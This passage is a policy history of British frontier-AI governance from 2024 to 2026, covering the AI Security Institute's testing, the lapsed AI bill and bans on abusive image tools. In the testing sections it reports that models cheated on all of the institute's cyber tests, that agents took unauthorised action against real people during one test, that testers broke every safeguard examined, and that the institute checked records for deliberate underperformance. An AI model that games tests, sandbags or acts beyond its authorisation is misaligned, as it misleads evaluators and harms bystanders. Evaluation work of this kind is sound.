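Meyer, whose article first appeared the evening before the speech, thought the institute no longer seemed focused on AI "running amok". He had some reason to think so, since the press release mentioned weapons, cyberattacks and crime but not loss of control. In Munich, however, Kyle said the institute's researchers wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems "would be catastrophic".

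The research agenda that the institute published in May 2025 is better evidence than either. In the introduction to AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, the institute adopted the new vocabulary and wrote of "serious security risks" that Britain must address to build public trust. The work underneath was broader than this suggests. Of the six areas of risk listed in Burges Salmon's *UK AI Security Institute research agenda published*, a law firm's summary, three go well beyond national security and crime:

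- autonomous systems, which covers AI taking harmful action without meaningful human oversight;
- societal resilience, which covers risks from the wide use of frontier AI across the economy and society;
- human influence, which covers AI that manipulates, persuades or deceives people.

According to The Independent, the institute's remit before the renaming already covered societal impacts, AI becoming autonomous, and the effectiveness of safety measures. The institute kept these subjects under its new name. It was also putting more weight on technical solutions, as UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap* noted, including better safeguards and research into alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. AISI's *Our priority research areas*, a later call for outside projects, offered funding for work on how to stop AI systems from carrying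 out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. This funding suggests that the institute had not given up on loss of control.

Work on social harms also continued. AISI said it had set up a Societal Resilience Team in response to problems that included chatbots steering young people towards self-harm and AI tools undermining learning in schools. In April 2026 it published research on reducing sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. By that June it was recruiting for a team called Societal Impacts through a job advertisement titled *Research Engineer*. The part of the announcement about bias was real, since bias is not one of the six areas in the 2025 agenda, but the effect on the rest of the research was small.

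### Continuity or a break

The main evidence for continuity is that the institute kept testing frontier models, kept its chair, continued working on most of the same subjects and gained another team. Access remained voluntary, and companies kept control over releases. Some critics complained that too little had changed. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours faster adoption of AI, wanted an "AI Solutions Institute" that would spread good practice. Its head of digital policy, Ayesha Bhatti, accused the government of "doubling down" on the old focus on narrow AI risk in ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025).

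Those who saw a break can point to changes in what the testing was for and whom it served. At Bletchley, Britain had sought a shared scientific understanding with China present, and its institute was to study harms to society as well as threats to the state. In Munich, Kyle called on the democratic world to unite to keep its lead in AI, brought defence scientists into the work, and reserved some results for allies. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, saw the defence partnership as a turn towards using frontier AI within the military and security services. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* warned that weaknesses in these systems could themselves threaten national security.

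The secrecy could be the more serious change for an evaluation-first policy, because if the institute stopped publishing, Parliament and the public would have little basis for judging whether voluntary testing was enough. The institute continued to publish, however, and in 2026 it released an evaluation of the cyber capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The turn towards allies was also less sharp than it looked, because Sunak had left China out of the testing session at Bletchley.

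On balance, the case for continuity is stronger for frontier AI. Labour had a convenient moment to shrink the institute or stop its work on loss of control when the American vice-president was openly scornful of AI safety, but it did neither. This is decent evidence that state testing had support in both main parties.

The way Kyle made the change gives less reason to expect the policy to last. The institute still had no basis in statute, so he could remove a subject from its work in a speech abroad and inform Parliament ten days later.

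## How the bill was postponed and then lapsed, 2025 to 2026

Kyle had intended the narrow bill to protect the institute from this kind of ministerial control, but the bill was already late when he spoke in Munich. Over the next fifteen months ministers postponed it, widened it and then left it out of the government's legislative programme. The closest any minister came to announcing its end was a remark to a committee in December 2025.

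### The date that passed in 2024

City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* cited three Labour sources as saying the bill was originally due before Christmas 2024. Kyle's public promises were less specific. On 3 December 2024 he told the Commons science committee that "the time has come" to put the voluntary code on a statutory footing, but he gave no date for the bill. His evidence, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024), was his strongest case for compulsion while in office. He doubted that anyone in the room could go on television and justify leaving such a powerful technology to a voluntary code among the companies. He also wanted an institute that no minister, himself included, could interfere with.

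### February 2025: "no Bill at the moment"

On 11 February, the day Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration, Lord Vallance told the same committee that ministers were committed to a bill and would limit it to frontier AI, but that he could offer no timetable. An MP asked whether Donald Trump's repeal of Joe Biden's executive order on AI had affected the drafting. Vallance replied that there was "no Bill at the moment", only discussions about what one might look like (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Work of the Science Minister*, 2025).

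Within weeks, *The Guardian*, as relayed by Computing, reported that the bill had been delayed until the summer at the earliest. Its sources disagreed about how much of the bill existed. A senior Labour source said there were still "no hard proposals". Another said that a bill had been ready before Christmas, but that ministers were reluctant to introduce it because it might make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Vallance's evidence supports the first account, though there could still have been a draft that ministers never adopted.

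Chi Onwurah, the committee's chair, had understood in November that the bill was coming soon. By March she was asking whether ministers had held it back in response to attacks on European regulation by JD Vance and Elon Musk. The department replied publicly, in a statement quoted by Jackson, that it was still refining its proposals and would launch a consultation in due course. It neither confirmed a delay nor gave a reason for one. Vallance told the Lords much the same on 29 April, according to Hansard.

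### June 2025: a bigger bill and a later date

In June ministers postponed the bill to the next parliamentary session and widened it to cover copyright as well as safety, according to Tech Monitor, which relays a *Guardian* report quoting Kyle. Unnamed sources said the bill would not be ready before the next King's Speech, which might not take place until May 2026. *UK delays AI bill at pivotal moment* (Hockley, 2025) also described reports of a "comprehensive" bill that would have to wait until the following summer.

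Ministers had consulted on letting AI companies train their models on copyrighted work, and newspapers and the creative industries campaigned against this. Peers then used a separate bill, the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which covered matters such as digital identity and health records, to try to make AI companies disclose their training data. They were about to vote on this again when news of the comprehensive bill came out. Promising to deal with copyright in a later law presumably helped ministers get the data bill through.

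The comprehensive bill also went against what Kyle had said. In the summer of 2024 he assured technology firms that his bill would not become a "Christmas tree", and in December he told MPs that he did not want to "tumble into" a law naming every possible use of AI. The comprehensive bill was narrower than that, but it meant that compulsory testing would now have to wait for a settlement between AI companies and the creative industries.

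Ministers' public answers that summer gave little sign that a text of the bill existed. On 25 June Chris Bryant, the minister for data protection and telecoms, said the government would introduce proposals on AI "as soon as we have" them. On 21 July Vallance told the Lords that it would be "very wrong" to rush (Hansard, 2025). In February he had described a bill limited to frontier models, but he now described one that "would go across", presumably meaning across sectors. Viscount Stansgate, a Labour peer, asked whether Parliament could examine a draft before the formal bill. Vallance promised wide engagement on the consultation but did not commit to a draft.

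### Kendall and the King's Speech of 2026

Liz Kendall replaced Kyle as technology secretary in September 2025. A PoliticsHome opinion article on her arrival, *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill to be further delayed*, urged her to deliver the law he had promised.

On 17 November a minister told the Lords that the government did not speculate about future sessions and could not confirm when a bill would come. The minister added that it would be premature to decide the "nature or timing" of legislation until talks on copyright had finished, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025).

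On 3 December Kendall told the Commons science committee that she did not expect an overarching AI bill in the session due to begin in mid-2026 (Hersey, 2025, *UK govt more focused on specific legislation than an AI bill*). She expected narrower laws on particular problems, such as protecting children online. In a later written answer, the government cited her testimony and said it would "not hesitate to act" if the evidence showed that it needed to do more.

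The copyright dispute was no closer to being settled. On 15 December Kendall (2025) gave Parliament the progress report that the new data Act required. According to PYMNTS, people briefed on the work told the *Financial Times* that officials no longer expected an AI bill in the May speech and that any change in the law might be delayed by another year. In March 2026 ministers retreated from their original copyright proposals.

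The King's Speech on 13 May contained no AI bill. Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, found the government's digital plans spread across bills on cybersecurity, health data, police reform, digital identity and other subjects. Ministers had never introduced an AI bill, so there was none for Parliament to vote down or the government to withdraw.

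The consultation never appeared either. Ministers had first promised it in July 2024, and their wording became steadily vaguer.

| Date | What ministers said about a consultation |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Kyle would launch it "shortly" |
| January 2025 | The department would deliver it in spring 2025 |
| February 2025 | Vallance expected it "in due course" |
| July 2025 | Ministers were "preparing" it |
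| November 2025 | Ministers would keep Parliament informed about "any consultations" |

A consultation would have committed the government to very little, but it would have made ministers say which models they wanted to cover and what companies would have to do. It would also have put the companies' objections on the record.

### Why ministers waited

Most of the evidence that ministers feared Washington comes from unnamed Labour sources. Their account is plausible given Vance's warning in Paris, which the Law Gazette expected British ministers to take note of. Queen Mary University of London connects the delay with a wider effort to avoid American tariffs. But the bill had missed its Christmas date before Trump returned to office. Fear of Washington also doesn't easily explain why ministers widened the bill in June, unless they did so partly to delay it. A law that added copyright duties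 to compulsory testing would have annoyed American developers more than the narrow bill.

The fear of losing investment overlaps with this, since most of that investment was American. The fear is hard to reconcile with Kyle's assurance to MPs that he was "merely" giving the existing code a statutory footing. If ministers expected such a law to drive companies away, they must have thought that companies would resent compulsion itself, or that the bill would do more than Kyle admitted.

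By November 2025 growth had become an argument for having no general AI law. A peer who advised AI businesses told the Lords that the European Union's AI Act had contributed to a 20% fall in the number of AI companies being formed there, and the minister agreed that Britain's approach was better. The European law covers much more than frontier models, so the comparison is weak evidence against a short British law on testing.

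The copyright dispute best explains why the bill stalled after June 2025. The dispute was real, and the minister in the Lords openly gave it as a reason to wait. But ministers had chosen to link copyright with testing, and they could have separated the two at any time and gone ahead with testing alone.

Ministers also seem not to have decided what the law should say, as suggested by the "no hard proposals" remark, Vallance's answers and the contradictions in their earlier descriptions of the bill. Vallance argued that too much regulation kills a fast-moving technology, that missing a danger is also a problem, and that taking time might give Britain the best rules in the field. His argument is reasonable, but governments usually resolve such doubts by publishing their options and asking for comments, which this government repeatedly promised to do and did not.

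Most likely, American hostility and worries about investment caused the February 2025 delay, and copyright then kept the bill off the legislative programme. Ministers' uncertainty made both delays easy, because there was no finished bill to abandon.

### The case for existing regulators

When MPs and peers asked why there was no new law, ministers often answered that existing laws already applied. "AI is not unregulated in the UK," Vallance wrote on 23 June 2025, listing data protection, competition and equality law along with rules for particular industries. The government thought regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use, for example by a hospital or an employer. In a written answer in March 2025, it called expert regulators "best placed" to do so.

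Kyle had argued in December 2024 that a single law meant to anticipate every use of AI, from helping radiographers read scans to helping the National Grid distribute power, would over-regulate. Medical regulators, for example, already know how to recognise a dangerous scanner. Ministers asked each regulator to assess how AI would affect its field and offered money to those without the skills. They also set up a Regulatory Innovation Office and pointed to "sandboxes", in which companies can test new products under a regulator's supervision.

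Critics replied that this left gaps even in ordinary uses. The Conservative peer Lord Holmes, whose *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (2026) rejected "wait and see", gave the example of recruitment, where no regulator is responsible for software that turns down job applicants. Allison Gardner, a member of the science committee, worried about handovers between regulators in the health service, where one body regulates a medical product and another inspects the care that uses it.

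The argument is weaker still for frontier models. Before a company releases a general-purpose model, nobody has put it to any particular use, so no sector regulator is responsible for it. Vallance had recognised this in February 2025, when he said the bill would cover only frontier AI because regulators could handle most of the rest. By November, ministers were citing those same regulators to explain why they had no bill.

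In July 2025, Viscount Colville, a crossbench peer, said that Google had released its Gemini 2.5 model that March without the safety documentation it had promised. He asked whether this strengthened the case for putting testing on a statutory basis. Vallance praised the institute's work with companies but did not answer the question.

The fullest version of the criticism came after Starmer had left office, in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The Labour-chaired committee found that, under a voluntary system, a company can keep a new model from the institute until its launch, stay silent about incidents, or do nothing when the institute disagrees with it about a model's safety. New entrants add to the problem, as Conservative ministers had warned in 2024. A year later Vallance told MPs that DeepSeek had shown there would be "more than a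 handful" of companies making large language models, and welcomed the competition.

### The 2026 testing plans

Late in Starmer's premiership, ministers again considered compulsory pre-release testing, but they had not finished work on it when he left office. The simplest version of such a law would require developers to submit their models to the institute before release, as the narrow bill was probably meant to do.

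Access is only one part of what a testing law might cover. *Guardrails for growth* treats the following as separate gaps in British law:

- a statutory power to obtain access to a model;
- independent verification of a company's safety claims;
- a requirement for evidence of safety before release;
- a power to restrict or halt deployment.

A law could fill the first gap and leave the others open, as the narrow bill might have done. Starmer's ministers did not introduce a bill that would have shown how far they meant to go, so the 2026 testing plans are not good evidence that they had come to support licensing.

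Ministers were also running out of time. The King's Speech had set the programme for the session without an AI bill, so they would have had to add one or amend another bill. Jones wrote that week that Starmer was facing his "sternest political test". By 8 July an MP on the science committee was asking Kendall about a possible new prime minister.

Kendall's evidence that day suggests frontier testing was not among her main concerns. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026), she was proudest of her investment in British AI, a ban on social media for under-16s and her work for women in science and technology. She said she would now turn to misinformation. She also complained that the Online Safety Act had taken eight years and was still not fully in force, and worried that technology companies would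 soon find a way round any very specific rules.

Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that by 11 September Andy Burnham had become prime minister and abolished DSIT, leaving parts of it without a department to move to. A bill already before Parliament could have survived the change, since Labour remained in government and the session continued, but unfinished work inside a department continues only if the new ministers want it.

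### Whether ministers delayed a law or rejected one

Starmer's ministers worked on compulsory testing near the beginning of his premiership and again near the end, which suggests they had no settled belief that access should stay voluntary. Most of their reasons for waiting were also temporary, such as an unresolved copyright dispute and a consultation that had not yet opened. If they had thought compulsion wrong in principle, they could have said so and avoided two years of questions about dates.

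But they never wanted the law enough to accept much trouble for it. They could move quickly on technology when they cared about the result. In July 2026 Kendall gave companies three months to stop children taking and sharing nude pictures of themselves, and said she would legislate if they failed. No frontier developer faced such a deadline. For the developers, a law that was always a year away had much the same effect as no law, because they could still decide whether to give the institute access.

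One of the reasons ministers gave, that AI is a global technology, does not weaken with time. In February 2025 Vallance told MPs that it was "pretty pointless" for a single country to end up with completely bespoke rules, but he was arguing for harmonisation and still said a bill would come. On 6 December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, Burnham's business secretary, used a similar argument to oppose having one. He rejected compulsory independent testing because a British law could restrict access to technology developed overseas, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his explanation in its headline. Britain could meet that objection only by acting with other countries, above all the United States, where most of the developers are.

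## What the institute tested, and on what terms

While ministers put off a law, the institute kept testing models, and in practice this work made up most of Britain's policy on frontier AI. It did much of the testing with the Americans. In April 2024, three months before the election, the two countries' institutes agreed to test advanced models jointly and to share research, expert staff and access to models, AISI announced. The American AI Safety Institute (US AISI) signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that August. FedScoop reported that, under those agreements, it would work with the British institute to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. Donald Trump's administration renamed US AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

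### One test, from agreement to release

In October 2024 the US and UK AI Safety Institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Their technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) describes their methods.

A test like this starts with an agreement between a developer and a government. The British government later published two of its own, both loosely worded. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) says only that the parties' work "may include" expanding OpenAI's existing partnership with the institute. Google DeepMind was more definite that December, when it agreed to give the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models" in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which runs for 36 months.

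Both memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding. Neither fixes how long the testers get, which versions of a model they see or what they may publish, and a company that withdraws faces no penalty. Separate technical agreements may cover some of this. Both memoranda also cover possible government use of the companies' models. OpenAI and the department would look at using OpenAI's models across government, and Google would explore a version of Gemini for civil servants. The Google memorandum states that taking part will neither help nor harm the company in future competitions for contracts. This clause is sensible because the department was again both tester and customer.

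The testers had limited time with the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October. They worked on a pre-release version and warned that an updated one might give different results. They also ran the tests on three public models: the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. The comparison matters because a new model adds less danger if people can already get the same help elsewhere.

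The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests. Staff first ran the model on a batch of practice tasks and checked the results for faults in the set-up that might have held the model back. They fixed those faults, ran the full set of tasks and wrote up their findings. In many tasks the model worked as an agent, taking a series of actions by itself. The testers gave it a goal and some software tools, and it proposed a step. Their system carried out the step on a sealed-off virtual computer and sent back the result, and this continued until the model finished or ran out of time.

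The institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before the model's release. They published findings on 19 November, four weeks after the release, but the British institute did not publish its biology results. The American institute did, and reported that without extra tools the model performed significantly worse than human experts in all but one of the categories it used. With tools, the model outperformed the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences.

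Anthropic was free to act on the findings or ignore them. It could also advertise the test, and its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* lists the joint testing among its efforts to work with outside experts. A customer could easily take that for a seal of approval. The institutes had tried to prevent this by writing that nobody should treat their results as indicating whether the model was safe or appropriate for release. The British institute also published only selected results and kept its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests. The trade body techUK (2024) had told its members that February to expect this.

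There are good reasons for that secrecy, especially in biology. But under this timetable, outsiders could not use evidence from a pre-release test to object to the release.

### Staff, money and models

The institute grew a good deal under Starmer. It had just over 30 technical researchers when Labour took office. A later AISI page, undated but written before DSIT was abolished, lists more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year. The institute had priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. Several of its leaders had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. In February 2026 it announced its first 60 grants for alignment research, from a £27 million fund it had built up with its partners.

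By October 2024 AISI had published results for four language models and carried out several pre-release tests. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 models. CAISI, its American counterpart, had completed over 40 assessments by May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The totals are not strictly comparable, because one model can go through several assessments, but AISI seems to have worked on a similar scale to CAISI even though most of the developers are in the United States.

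This spending strongly suggests that ministers were still interested in frontier AI. In October 2026, Burnham's government promised the institute another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

### Two years of results

On 18 December 2025 the institute published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public overview of its findings. The report covers models that companies released between 2022 and October 2025. Testers normally ran each task ten times per model and tracked the best result so far.

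| What the models attempted | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended biology questions | About 40% below PhD-level experts (2022) | Up to 60% above them |
| Cyber tasks suited to a junior professional | Under 9% success (late 2023) | 50% success |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% success (late 2023) | Over 40% success |
| Simplified steps towards copying themselves to other computers | Under 5% success (early 2023) | Over 60% success |

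The biology comparison is relative. People with PhDs scored 38% on a set of more than 280 hard questions, so a model that did 60% better scored about 61%.

A model's quiz score is weak evidence of danger if the same answers are in a textbook, so the institute also measured how much a model adds to what people can already do. Non-experts who used a frontier model to write a plan for a laboratory procedure had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable one, compared with those who had only the internet. Someone with a workable plan may still fail at the experiment, but AISI said that in its internal studies novices with a model could also succeed at difficult practical work.

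The testers found ways round the safeguards of every system they examined. This took an expert about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. AISI attributed most such differences to how much work the developer had put into its defences, and found that more capable models were not reliably better protected.

The renamed institute's research went beyond spying and crime. On loss of control, researchers checked more than 2,700 records of past tests for cases where models had deliberately done badly to hide their abilities. They found none, though they accepted that their methods might have missed some. They also surveyed 2,028 people in Britain, a third of whom had used AI for emotional support or company in the previous year.

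The government said in its factsheet (UK government, 2025) that it was publishing the findings to improve public understanding and shape responsible debate. The overview has a serious gap for that purpose, because AISI named no models or companies in its own results. MPs could learn that some developers protected their products far better than others, but not which developers they were.

The figures also went out of date quickly. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and two models released that spring exceeded that trend, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports.

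### The test of Claude Mythos Preview

One of those two models was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. This time the institute named the model, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test.

In the first test, the model had to break into practice systems and find hidden text. It succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, averaged over five runs. Before April 2025, no model could complete any task at that level.

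The second was a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimated it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before, and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed another simulation, based on industrial equipment. A month later, a newer version finished the network simulation in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

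These networks were easier targets than many real ones because they had no defenders watching for an attack and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had network access, but AISI could not say whether well-defended systems were at risk.

That was useful for a government body to establish. Anthropic had called the model dangerous enough to justify a programme costing over $100 million to secure critical software, and the research group Epoch AI noted in its review of the evidence that sceptics thought the company was exaggerating. Sunak had worried about companies marking their own homework, presumably because they might play down a danger. Companies can also gain from making their products sound formidable, and a tester with nothing to sell can check for exaggeration as well as understatement.

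The institute could test open models without a company's permission, since anyone can download them, but only after their release. In summer 2026 AISI found that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A dangerous ability first seen in a closed model may therefore be freely available within a year. AISI and CAISI also assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American ones. Kyle had asked for this sort of work in Munich.

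### Results that changed something

There is good evidence that the institute's findings changed products. From May to August 2025 its staff examined OpenAI's protections against biological misuse while the company was still building them. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), the two teams met about once a week, and the testers saw prototypes and internal documents that no outside attacker would have. They submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI fixed faults in its products, changed how it enforced its rules and retrained some of its monitoring systems. The institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end.

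Anthropic gave the British and American testers similar access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that one fault the testers found led the company to restructure its safeguards rather than fix only that fault.

Both accounts come from companies that chose what to disclose and had an interest in looking cooperative. But the companies admitted faults in their own products, and NIST, the American agency that houses CAISI, also credited the joint work with concrete security improvements. A written answer to Parliament in March 2026 said that the institute had found many vulnerabilities, which developers fixed before release.

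Cases in which a result changed a government decision are much harder to find. Kyle cited the institute's findings when he reorganised it in February 2025. Its staff shared results with departments responsible for critical infrastructure, and worked with the National Cyber Security Centre on advice for people defending computer networks. In June 2026 a minister told the Lords that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Claude Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before their release, and had used that access to identify risks. In that statement, the minister did not identify anything the government had done differently as a result.

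The most important decision was whether to legislate. Sunak had put it off partly because ministers did not yet know enough to write a good law. By December 2025 they had two years of results from more than 30 models, including evidence that every safeguard tested could fail. Kendall still expected no general AI bill in the next session. Lack of knowledge was no longer a convincing reason to wait, though she may well have had others.

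### Why passing a test proves little

A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't rule one out, because somebody may later find a better way to elicit it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's testers had a short period before release, while users have months to experiment, and the testers said that users would probably discover more than they had.

The institute acknowledged other limits on its tests. It usually ran them remotely, on the developer's computers. It often could not retrain a model for a particular purpose, as a determined user might, and it used less computing power than it could have. In 2026 it reported that raising the limit on computing power changed both how capable a model appeared and how fast the whole field seemed to be moving. A reassuring result may therefore reflect that limit rather than what the model can do.

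Cheating by the models made matters worse. In July 2026 AISI reported finding it in all of its cyber capability tests. If a model takes a shortcut, its score no longer measures the skill the testers set out to study.

Testing could also do harm. Later in 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. By October it had tightened the security of its testing systems and said that more work remained. Tests meant to find dangerous behaviour will sometimes provoke it, which is an argument for better containment and for outside scrutiny of the institute as well as the companies.

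The institute could not demand access to a model or delay its release, so the developer decided how to respond to even a clear finding of danger. In October 2025 a peer asked whether ministers planned to give the institute binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government, described its job as scientific research and pointed to existing regulators, as ministers usually did. She did not say what would happen if the testers found something alarming and the company released the model anyway.

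### Would legal powers have cost it access?

The main defence of this arrangement is that companies show a collaborator things they would hide from a regulator. Oliver Ilott, then the institute's director, said that developers submitted models because they wanted to know about problems in them, according to MLex. The work with OpenAI and Anthropic supports his account. Its value came from frequent meetings, unfinished designs and candid internal documents, all of which would be difficult to compel by law. A company facing a possible penalty might have shared only the finished model and dealt with the institute through a lawyer.

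This is a strong argument against replacing cooperation with compulsion, but Kyle's narrow bill need not have done that. Companies could have gone on volunteering more than the legal minimum. The prospect of a law did not frighten them off. Ministers were publicly promising binding rules throughout the summer of 2025, when OpenAI's engineers were meeting the testers every week and the company signed its memorandum with DSIT. But a repeatedly delayed promise is less frightening than an Act, so this evidence is limited.

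The argument about talent is similar. The institute, AISI, recruited researchers who could have earned far more at the companies they were testing, and said it was designed like a start-up within government. The Tony Blair Institute pointed out that many regulators lack resources and technical expertise in AI. Good researchers may plausibly prefer studying models to enforcing rules. But the regulators' weakness may come more from pay and hiring rules than from their legal powers, and Parliament could have given AISI a statutory basis without changing its pay or research.

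Ministers could also have kept the testers out of enforcement and given another body the power to require access or delay a release. Companies would probably have become somewhat more guarded, knowing that the findings might reach that body, but the institute could have taken a dangerous result there when a developer disagreed with it. The case for cooperation is a good reason to separate testing from enforcement, but a much weaker reason to have no enforcement at all. It also assumes that companies will continue to give access, which a dispute in September 2026 put in doubt.

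## What Starmer's government banned and what it would not ban

Starmer's government chose testing over prohibition for frontier models but was willing to ban other kinds of AI. In one sentence, Labour's manifesto had promised binding rules for frontier developers and a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. Two years later, ministers had banned the deepfakes and two kinds of software that make sexual images, but had not introduced a bill on frontier models.

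Both software bans are in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which Parliament passed that spring. The deepfake ban is in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which peers had tried to use in the copyright dispute.

| Target | Law | What it forbids | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate deepfakes of adults | Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, section 138 | Creating one, or asking for one, without the person's consent | In force since 6 February 2026 |
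| "Nudification" tools | Crime and Policing Act 2026, section 99 | Making, adapting or supplying one; up to three years in prison | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| Child abuse image generators | Crime and Policing Act 2026, section 72 | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying one; up to five years in prison | Not yet in force in late July 2026 |

### Models built to produce child abuse images

Making, possessing or sharing AI-generated images of child sexual abuse was already a crime in Britain, but the models that produced them were legal. Offenders take an ordinary image model and train it further on abuse images, or on pictures of a particular child, and some sell the resulting models. According to the government's factsheet on the Crime and Policing Act 2026, the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that tracks such material, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from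 13 the year before. The foundation also found a web page with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

The new offence in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 covers any program or online service made or adapted to create these images. This is an outright prohibition, since a good result in a safety test would be no defence. But it does not cover companies that build general image models. The government wrote in its factsheet that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and that it targets people who optimise models for abuse.

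The Act also lets ministers permit chosen organisations to hold the banned models for testing, because the ban would otherwise prevent this.

### The dispute over Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot available on his social network, X. In December 2025 X launched a feature for editing images with Grok, and users began using it to undress people in photographs. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the last week of the year. It found that 53% contained people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of these images showed women, according to Computer Weekly.

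Grok probably generated millions of sexualised images. TheyWorkForYou's *Preventative regulation for AI-generated sexualised imagery* (2026) reproduces a letter to the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, in which 48 signatories cited the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of three million photorealistic ones. Thousands appeared to show children.

X first responded by limiting the image tool to paying subscribers. In *Secretary of State statement to the House of Commons*, Kendall (2026) told MPs on 12 January that this was "monetising abuse". Sharing an intimate deepfake without consent was already illegal, and she said that creating one would become illegal that week. Parliament had passed that offence the year before, but ministers had not brought it into force. Three days after her statement, a minister signed the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations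 2026, which set 6 February as the date the offence would take effect.

In the Lords debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Social Media*, a Liberal Democrat peer pointed out that the government had held the power to do this for months and asked why it had waited for a crisis.

Kendall also confirmed that the government would legislate for the ban it had announced in December on nudification apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The resulting offence covers software that a reasonable person would think was made or supplied for that purpose. Suppliers have a defence if they can prove that they took all reasonable steps to stop people making such images without consent. Company directors who agree to the offence can also be guilty of it.

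It is doubtful whether this law would apply to Grok. Kendall described its targets as tools "designed to create" non-consensual images, and Grok has many other uses. A prosecutor might argue that the image editor was a separate service, in which case the company would have to show what precautions it had taken. Police initially had little help with such questions because the Home Office did not publish its guidance, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), until 15 October, three and a half months after the offence took effect.

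The government's main legal tool against X was the Online Safety Act of 2023, which requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content and act against it. Ofcom, the media regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on the day of Kendall's statement. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the worst cases can ask a court to block a site in Britain.

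Kendall said the investigation must not take "months and months". Nine months later, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open. Ofcom had found a gap in the site's age checks for pornography. X closed the gap, and Ofcom then narrowed the case to illegal content. It had not found that X broke the law.

In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, by then AI minister under Burnham, said of the episode that he was proud to have stood up to "the richest man in the world" and seen Britain's position upheld in practice. That is partly true, since X changed its systems and Ofcom disclosed new restrictions on Grok in October. But a Reuters investigation found that Grok was still producing sexualised images even when users told it that the people in them had not consented, according to The News International's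 *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

The dispute also bears on why ministers never legislated on frontier AI. Fear of upsetting Washington was one of the likelier reasons for the delay in early 2025. A year later, the same government threatened an American technology company with enormous fines and a possible block. It was evidently willing to risk some American displeasure when voters were angry and the victims were easy to identify.

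### A power over chatbots

Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act mainly for search engines and for sites where users share material with each other. The Act is hard to apply to a chatbot that answers one person in private. Section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 therefore lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to AI services by regulations, without a new Act.

The power applies to any internet service that can generate content with AI, which would include the main products of every frontier developer. Ministers could require these companies to assess risks and change how they design their services, and could let Ofcom fine them for failing to do so. They could also apply the rules to services based abroad that have links to Britain. By the end of 2026, ministers must either put draft regulations before Parliament or report on their progress.

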